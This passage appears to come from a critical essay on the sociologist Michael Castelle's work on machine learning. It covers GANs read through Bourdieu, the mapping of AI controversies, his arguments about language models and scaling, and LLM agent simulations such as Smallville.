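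Castelle also co-wrote a 2022 paper on tutors in the gig economy. The paper uses computational grounded theory, in which a program finds patterns in a body of text and researchers then interpret them by close reading.

### Social theory in a pair of networks

Castelle's other early project concerned the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method in 2014, and it became known for realistic pictures of people who do not exist. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024), a case study of a GAN that produces faces, describes the training as a game between the two networks.

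The first network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into a picture, *G(z)*. The discriminator gives a real or fake picture a score, *D*, from 0 for certainly fake to 1 for certainly real. Suppose it gives a real photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.2. Training adjusts the discriminator to move the first score closer to 1 and the second closer to 0. It then leaves the discriminator alone and adjusts the generator so that its fakes score higher. These two steps alternate many thousands of times.

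In the original version, training uses a single quantity for both networks, the average of log *D(x)* over real pictures *x* plus the average of log(1 − *D(G(z))*) over fakes. Training the discriminator raises it, and training the generator lowers it. Ideally the networks reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing on its own. The fakes are then statistically the same as the real pictures, and the discriminator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

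The generator never receives a real photograph. It learns what one looks like only from how the discriminator classifies its attempts, and the discriminator also changes in response to those attempts. This mutual adjustment would understandably interest a sociologist.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks in a generative adversarial network to counterfeiters and police. In the blog essay *Against Synthesis*, jzstafura interprets that comparison as describing a communicative system. Castelle gave his own interpretation in "The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks", an extended abstract for the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Barcelona in January 2020.

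In his machine learning module, Castelle teaches GANs in the same week as the habitus, Bourdieu's name for the habits of judgment and action that people acquire from their surroundings, and that make members of a social class resemble each other in taste. For example, a child who grows up among musicians learns both to recognize a good performance and to give one, and each ability improves the other. A GAN divides these abilities between two networks and trains each against the other. In his dissertation, Castelle had criticized Bourdieu for neglecting technology, but he evidently found the concept useful for thinking about GANs.

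The parallel helps explain how a program can pick up a style that nobody has written down as rules. It is weaker as an account of society, because Bourdieu wanted to explain how classes keep their advantages from one generation to the next, and a GAN is only two networks trained against each other on a single objective. Nothing in its training corresponds to a class, unless one counts the people who chose the photographs.

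### End-to-end sociology

Jonathan Roberge and Castelle want to include those people. Roberge works on digital culture at the Institut National de la Recherche Scientifique in Montreal, and he and Castelle wrote the opening chapter of *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*. The book came out at the end of 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, so scholars cite it under both years.

In their chapter, Roberge and Castelle propose what they call an end-to-end sociology of machine learning. Engineers call a system end-to-end when they train it as a whole, from raw input to final output, instead of building each stage separately. Roberge and Castelle want sociologists to study the field as a whole too, from its history through research and construction to its political effects, "and back again".

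People often explain the harms of AI by tracing them to an earlier cause. For instance, a face recognition system might misidentify dark-skinned people because the company trained it on too few dark-skinned faces. Roberge and Castelle think such explanations tend to lead to purely technical remedies, such as adding more faces. They call this outlook largely positivist, meaning roughly that it treats a social problem as something to measure and correct. In their view, it leaves out the "sociotechnical genesis" of AI, the many decisions through which people came to build such systems.

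Castelle's abuse classifiers are a good test of this argument. Someone looking upstream for the cause of the poor StackOverflow scores would find inconsistent flags and recommend better labels. Someone doing an end-to-end study would also ask why researchers hold contests about isolated comments, and how deleting comments changes the conversations that supply the next dataset. Those questions are worthwhile, but most of the Wikipedia comments the networks missed had odd spellings, and a technical remedy seems right for those.

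Roberge and Castelle also object to the label "black box", which people use for neural networks because their workings are hard to understand. The objection fits the rest of their program, since the label draws attention to the inside of a finished network and away from the people who made it. The label is also slightly misleading, because the engineers can inspect every number in the network. But it describes a real difficulty, since someone can read all the numbers without learning why the network gave a particular answer.

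Their sharpest remark concerns a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Roberge and Castelle say that people who saw it as a sign of coming superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, know only one social theory, game theory. Game theory studies how parties with fixed aims should choose when the result depends on what others choose. The remark has some merit, and Castelle's work on GANs offers an alternative, since it uses Bourdieu's ideas to analyze a system that its inventors described as a game. But the remark is about what those people have read, so it has no bearing on whether they were right about where the technology was going.

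Scholars in critical AI studies, the field named in the book's subtitle, have cited it. McKelvey and colleagues (2024), introducing a special journal issue on AI and publicity, cite it as one of four works on the future of the field. They write mostly about the public end of the process, including product launches and a leak by some of OpenAI's beta testers in protest at one of them. This is only part of the range that Roberge and Castelle asked for, which would be hard for any single study to cover in full.

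## Language models and linguistic anthropology, 2022 to 2026

Roberge and Castelle had called for studies that follow machine learning from research to politics, and they soon took part in a large one. Shaping AI was a three-year project on arguments about AI in Britain, France, Germany and Canada between 2012 and 2022. According to the University of Warwick's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, the sociologist Noortje Marres led the British team, Castelle was its co-investigator, and Roberge was one of the partners in Canada. *AI as super-controversy* (Marres, Castelle and colleagues, 2024), an article on the British study, lists Castelle second among its five authors. It is unclear which parts of the work were his.

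In autumn 2021 the team asked experts on AI and society based in Britain to name the most important controversies of the previous ten years, including any that people might have overlooked. They mentioned facial recognition most often. The team then chose disputes for which the experts had cited many research publications, and collected tweets about them in the first half of 2022. *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022*, the data record, covers six disputes. The team's report, *Shifting AI controversies* (University of Warwick, 2023), discusses five of them.

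The team compared the shapes of the Twitter conversations. In *The Shape-Shifter*, Gobbo, Marres and colleagues call a conversation deep if people answer each other in long chains, and wide if many replies branch off from one tweet. In March 2023 about 35 experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts met in London to evaluate the disputes. Small groups used cardboard strips and plasticine to model how relevant each dispute was, who took part, how local it was, who had power, and how easy it was to resolve.

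| Dispute | Main topics on Twitter | Easy to resolve? |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending | Bias, datasets, racism, transparency | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's access to British hospital data | Data protection, consent, the purpose of sharing | Partly |
| Predicting sexual orientation from photographs | Harm, validity, pseudoscience, bias | No |
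| Large language models | Corporate research culture, women in technology, environmental impact | No |
| Deep learning as the way to human-level AI | Human and machine learning, whether deep learning was "hitting a wall" | Mostly |

The last verdict is surprising, since researchers have argued about deep learning for years. But the participants thought a solution would depend on public understanding and monitoring, so they were apparently judging how to manage machine learning's harms rather than whether it could produce human-level AI.

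Above all, the team found that experts objected to how companies build AI as well as to how people use it. They complained about secrecy, the exploitation of workers, the use of personal data without consent and the environmental harm caused by large models. In all five disputes, people worried that a few technology companies had too much power. Regulators, by contrast, were concentrating on particular uses of AI.

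This is good evidence of what concerned one community of British experts, but specialists in AI and society were always likely to mention power. A survey of engineers might have produced a different list. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* objects more broadly to studies that invite people to define controversies. It argues that such studies favor people who can put their objections as a reasoned critique, whereas much public engagement with AI is closer to political hostility.

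Some of Castelle's colleagues later compared experts' answers from all four countries in *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres et al., 2026). They found that older disputes tended to concern a particular system and the people it affected. Disputes about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, touched on many more topics but had weaker ties to each. The researchers think the older kind is more useful for democratic control because the people involved have something specific at stake.

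### Scale and superhuman intelligence

In July 2024 Castelle gave his own view on how far deep learning could go, in a conference talk about large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and it writes by repeating this prediction. In his abstract, *Contextualizing high-dimensional communication*, Castelle argues that linguistic anthropology can help explain the successes and failures of LLMs.

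Castelle points out that the engineers who built language models succeeded while ignoring influential theories in linguistics and cognitive science. In his view, when they trained models such as ChatGPT to hold conversations, they unknowingly adopted an idea more common in the humanities and social sciences, that people make sense of things by interacting. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) makes the related argument that because all use of language involves cultural concepts, a model that learns from human writing also learns something about culture.

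The limits involve context, as they did with Castelle's abuse classifiers, because an LLM has only the text it receives. In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) recommends the linguistic anthropologist Paul Kockelman's term "co-text" for the words around a word, because "context" also covers the rest of the situation.

Castelle calls it "arguably misguided" to believe that more data, longer training and larger networks will probably lead to superhuman intelligence. Like other theories that locate thinking in an individual, he argues, this belief plays down the roles of bodies, interaction and context in human communication. For example, someone who says "put it there" can usually point with a hand. People can also clear up misunderstandings as they talk, and they adjust how they speak to the occasion.

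AI progress since 2024 counts against this argument. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They did this without human bodies or upbringing. At least in parts of mathematics, then, a machine without the things Castelle lists can do what no person had managed.

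It is harder to say how much of this came from scale. Developers made models larger and trained them for longer, but they also rewarded them for correct answers to problems that a computer could check, let them work for longer before answering, and connected them to tools such as proof checkers. A finished system's achievements do not show how much each change contributed. A believer in scale could reply that several of these changes are also ways of using more computing power, and Castelle himself counts longer training as scale. The results are therefore strong evidence that these methods can achieve a great deal together, but much weaker evidence that a bigger network alone would have been enough.

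Mathematics is also an easy case in one respect, because a written proof should contain nearly everything a trained reader needs to check it. Castelle's reasons apply better to cases such as a quarrel between old friends, in which much of what matters goes unsaid. But even if he is right that people need bodies and one another to communicate as they do, it does not follow that a machine needs them to become more intelligent than people.

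Castelle does not seem to have made any public statement of his own on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), existential risk or regulation.

### *Language Machines*

Castelle next set out to persuade linguistic anthropologists to study LLMs. He edited "Language Machines", a special issue of the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, with Siri Lamoureaux of Emlyon Business School and Anna Weichselbraun of the University of Vienna. Their introduction, *Language machines* (Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun, 2026), first appeared online in 2025.

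The three editors argue that LLMs challenge linguistic anthropologists as well as linguists, because the models produce humanlike language without a set of rules. They trace linguistic anthropology's neglect of language technology to disciplinary boundaries and language ideologies. Castelle had used the concept of language ideologies in 2018 to criticize engineers building abuse classifiers. He and his co-editors apply it to anthropologists, whose own beliefs about language had helped keep machines out of their research.

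They want linguistic anthropologists to study LLMs as technologies that people make and use in particular social settings. Anthropologists can examine how people interpret a model's words as signs, how conversations with it proceed, and what its makers and users believe about language. Engineers' accuracy tests don't usually cover these topics. For example, an anthropologist might watch office workers use a chatbot and ask when they treat its reply as advice, a draft, or an excuse.

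The journal's editor announced the introduction and the first six articles on February 25, 2026, with more to come (Babel 2026, *New Special Issue (Language Machines) and Virtual Issues published in the JLA!*). The Society for Linguistic Anthropology held an online launch on April 17. The program in *Language Machines* (Graan 2026) lists all three editors of the issue, three contributors and a guest, Beth Semel of Princeton. According to the *JRAI thematic cluster* announcement, Semel and one of the contributors, Courtney Handman, also wrote for a separate group of articles on the linguistic anthropology of AI, which Webb Keane and Constantine Nakassis introduced in another journal. The neglect that Castelle and his co-editors describe was evidently ending.

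### Sociology's trouble with language

In August 2026 Castelle published *Is Language Social Action?*, a commentary addressed to sociologists, in the journal *Sociologica*. He takes the claim that language is social action from the linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein. On this view, talk makes up part of social life as well as describing it. Castelle thinks sociologists were badly prepared for LLMs because so few of them had taken the idea seriously.

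Castelle starts with Auguste Comte, who in the 1830s rejected a new "science of ideas" that included the study of signs. Marx, Durkheim and Weber then paid little attention to how people speak and write. Weber wrote at length about commands, rules and files, but not about their wording.

Erving Goffman and Harold Garfinkel made everyday talk important to sociology in the 1960s, and some of their successors recorded and transcribed conversations in great detail. Castelle's criticism is that these sociologists studied talk to find out how people coordinate and keep social life orderly, but did not think of that order as made of language. Most other sociologists went no further than the British philosopher J.L. Austin's point that to say "I promise" is to do something.

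Other fields overlooked different things. Computer scientists preferred Noam Chomsky's theory, which described sentence structure with formal rules and had little to do with everyday use. STS scholars learned from the study of conversation but did not treat language as central to technology. Linguistic anthropologists considered language central to everything social but rarely mentioned computers.

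Castelle observes that papers at leading language-processing conferences increasingly cite linguistic anthropologists and scholars of conversation, but rarely cite STS or recent sociological theory. His three examples, from 2025 and 2026, show that some computer scientists read this work on language, but three papers are too few to establish a trend.

#### Agents that never speak

He then turns to agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple individuals, called agents, follow rules and interact. In the economist Thomas Schelling's famous 1971 model of segregation, agents from two groups live side by side, and those with too few neighbors of their own group move. Even a slight preference for similar neighbors can leave the groups living largely apart.

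Agents in such models trade, cooperate or move house, but Castelle has "yet to see them 'speak', even metaphorically." Schelling's agents cannot start a rumor about a neighborhood or persuade a neighbor to stay. Computer scientists gave some other software agents languages, but these were special codes for exchanging information. Most sentences are hard to fit on a short list of options, and Castelle thinks the modelers left out speech partly because they imagined action as economists do, as an individual's choice from such a list.

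Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) point out an advantage of this simplicity in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, an essay in the same issue. Whoever builds a traditional model knows exactly why an agent did something, because they wrote the rule. But they also see limits in this simplicity, since Schelling's model takes two groups and their preferences for granted, and in a real city those are what a sociologist would most need to explain.

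#### Text as data

Computational social scientists treated language mostly as a source of measurements. In the 2000s and 2010s they used programs to sort documents by topic or score them for positive and negative feeling. Later they used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to measure associations such as those between objects and social class. Castelle objects that they seldom had a theory of how the texts affected anyone. For example, a researcher might count the newspapers that called a strike a riot without asking how the word affected the strikers.

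His main example is a 2016 review in which James Evans and Pedro Aceves described text as "layers removed from the 'social games'" that interest sociologists. Evans had co-taught the course that introduced Castelle to the social sciences. Castelle also notes exceptions, including French researchers who had explicitly treated written statements as actions.

He criticizes Evans again over a 2025 article on simulation with LLMs, in which Kozlowski and Evans explained that earlier modelers used simple agents partly because "specifying realistic actors posed a daunting challenge". Castelle finds this too polite because it omits the modelers' hostility or aversion to the idea that language makes up much of social life. But his own history supports Kozlowski and Evans's explanation. He says conversational programs were still a disappointment in the 2010s, so a modeler who wanted talking agents would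 have struggled to build them. Some modelers may also have disliked this view of language, but Castelle offers little direct evidence that they did.

### *The Sims* and Smallville

LLMs made talking agents possible. Castelle's example is Smallville, a small town in a simple video-game world that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. *The Sims*, a computer game in which players look after simulated people, inspired Smallville, but the two work very differently.

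Will Wright, the designer of *The Sims*, drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation to give each character a set of needs, such as hunger, comfort and hygiene. The game stores each need as a number that falls over time. When a character's hunger score gets low, a refrigerator becomes more attractive, and eating there raises the score. Every action is a choice among nearby objects to satisfy one of a few needs.

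In Smallville, each resident starts with a paragraph about who they are. The program sends descriptions of the resident and the situation to ChatGPT, which writes what the resident does or says next. Residents' goals are written as sentences, and no score rewards a resident for reaching them. Later researchers dropped the map and had another LLM run the world, like the "dungeon master" who narrates a tabletop role-playing game.

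Castelle emphasizes how many things such an agent could do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each player has two moves. An LLM chooses each token from about 100,000, so a twenty-token remark could in principle be any of about 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, sequences. But nearly all of them would be gibberish, and a program that picked tokens at random would have the same number of possible sequences. This range distinguishes Smallville's residents from the players in a simple game, but it does not make their behavior social.

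#### Does producing tokens count?

Castelle leaves this open, saying that an answer would require a much closer look at how LLMs and simulations work. The answer also depends on what one means by social action. Weber's classic definition requires a person to attach a meaning to the action and take other people's behavior into account. A Smallville resident's words respond to what other residents have said, because the program includes what they said in the text it sends to the model. It is much more doubtful that the resident means anything by its reply.

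The theory of Andrew Abbott, Castelle's doctoral advisor, suits Smallville better. Abbott regards people and groups as "constant by-products of repeated action" rather than as agents who exist first and then act, and he thinks later events can change what an earlier action was. A resident of Smallville is little more than a growing record of what it and others have done and said, and Castelle asks what could describe it better than Abbott's theory. The theory fits well, but its definition of people and groups may be too broad. It could also include cases few sociologists would want to study, such as two email accounts that build up a record of repeated action by sending each other automatic out-of-office replies.

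Castelle also has reservations about the agents, because they have no bodies and the model behind them does not learn from each conversation by adjusting the strengths of its connections. An agent remembers the previous day only because the program keeps a written record and feeds it back to the model. In August 2026, Castelle called continual learning without such a record "an as-yet-unsurmounted research problem".

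He also notes that one model plays every resident and that the residents tend to sound too formal, which Park and colleagues suspected was a result of how OpenAI had trained the model. Castelle thinks the shared model makes the achievement more impressive. It also makes Smallville a strange society, since one model writes both sides of a disagreement between neighbors. Park and colleagues compared the residents to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency.

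Castelle suggests that simulations such as Smallville may be an "existence proof" that language is social action. This goes too far, because Park and colleagues built Smallville so that every action had to begin as text. They discovered that a language model can produce believable social behavior, but their simulation could not have shown that human society works the same way.

Törnberg and Uitermark also warn that LLMs are trained on a great deal of social science, so agents in a situation like Schelling's may segregate because his famous result was in the training data. They add that a simulation can look realistic without matching how things happen in the real world, and that nobody can easily explain why an LLM agent made a particular choice. They share Castelle's hope that LLMs will make modelers take meaning seriously. But they think talking agents will do little to explain power, institutions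 and inequality, which Castelle's commentary covers much less.
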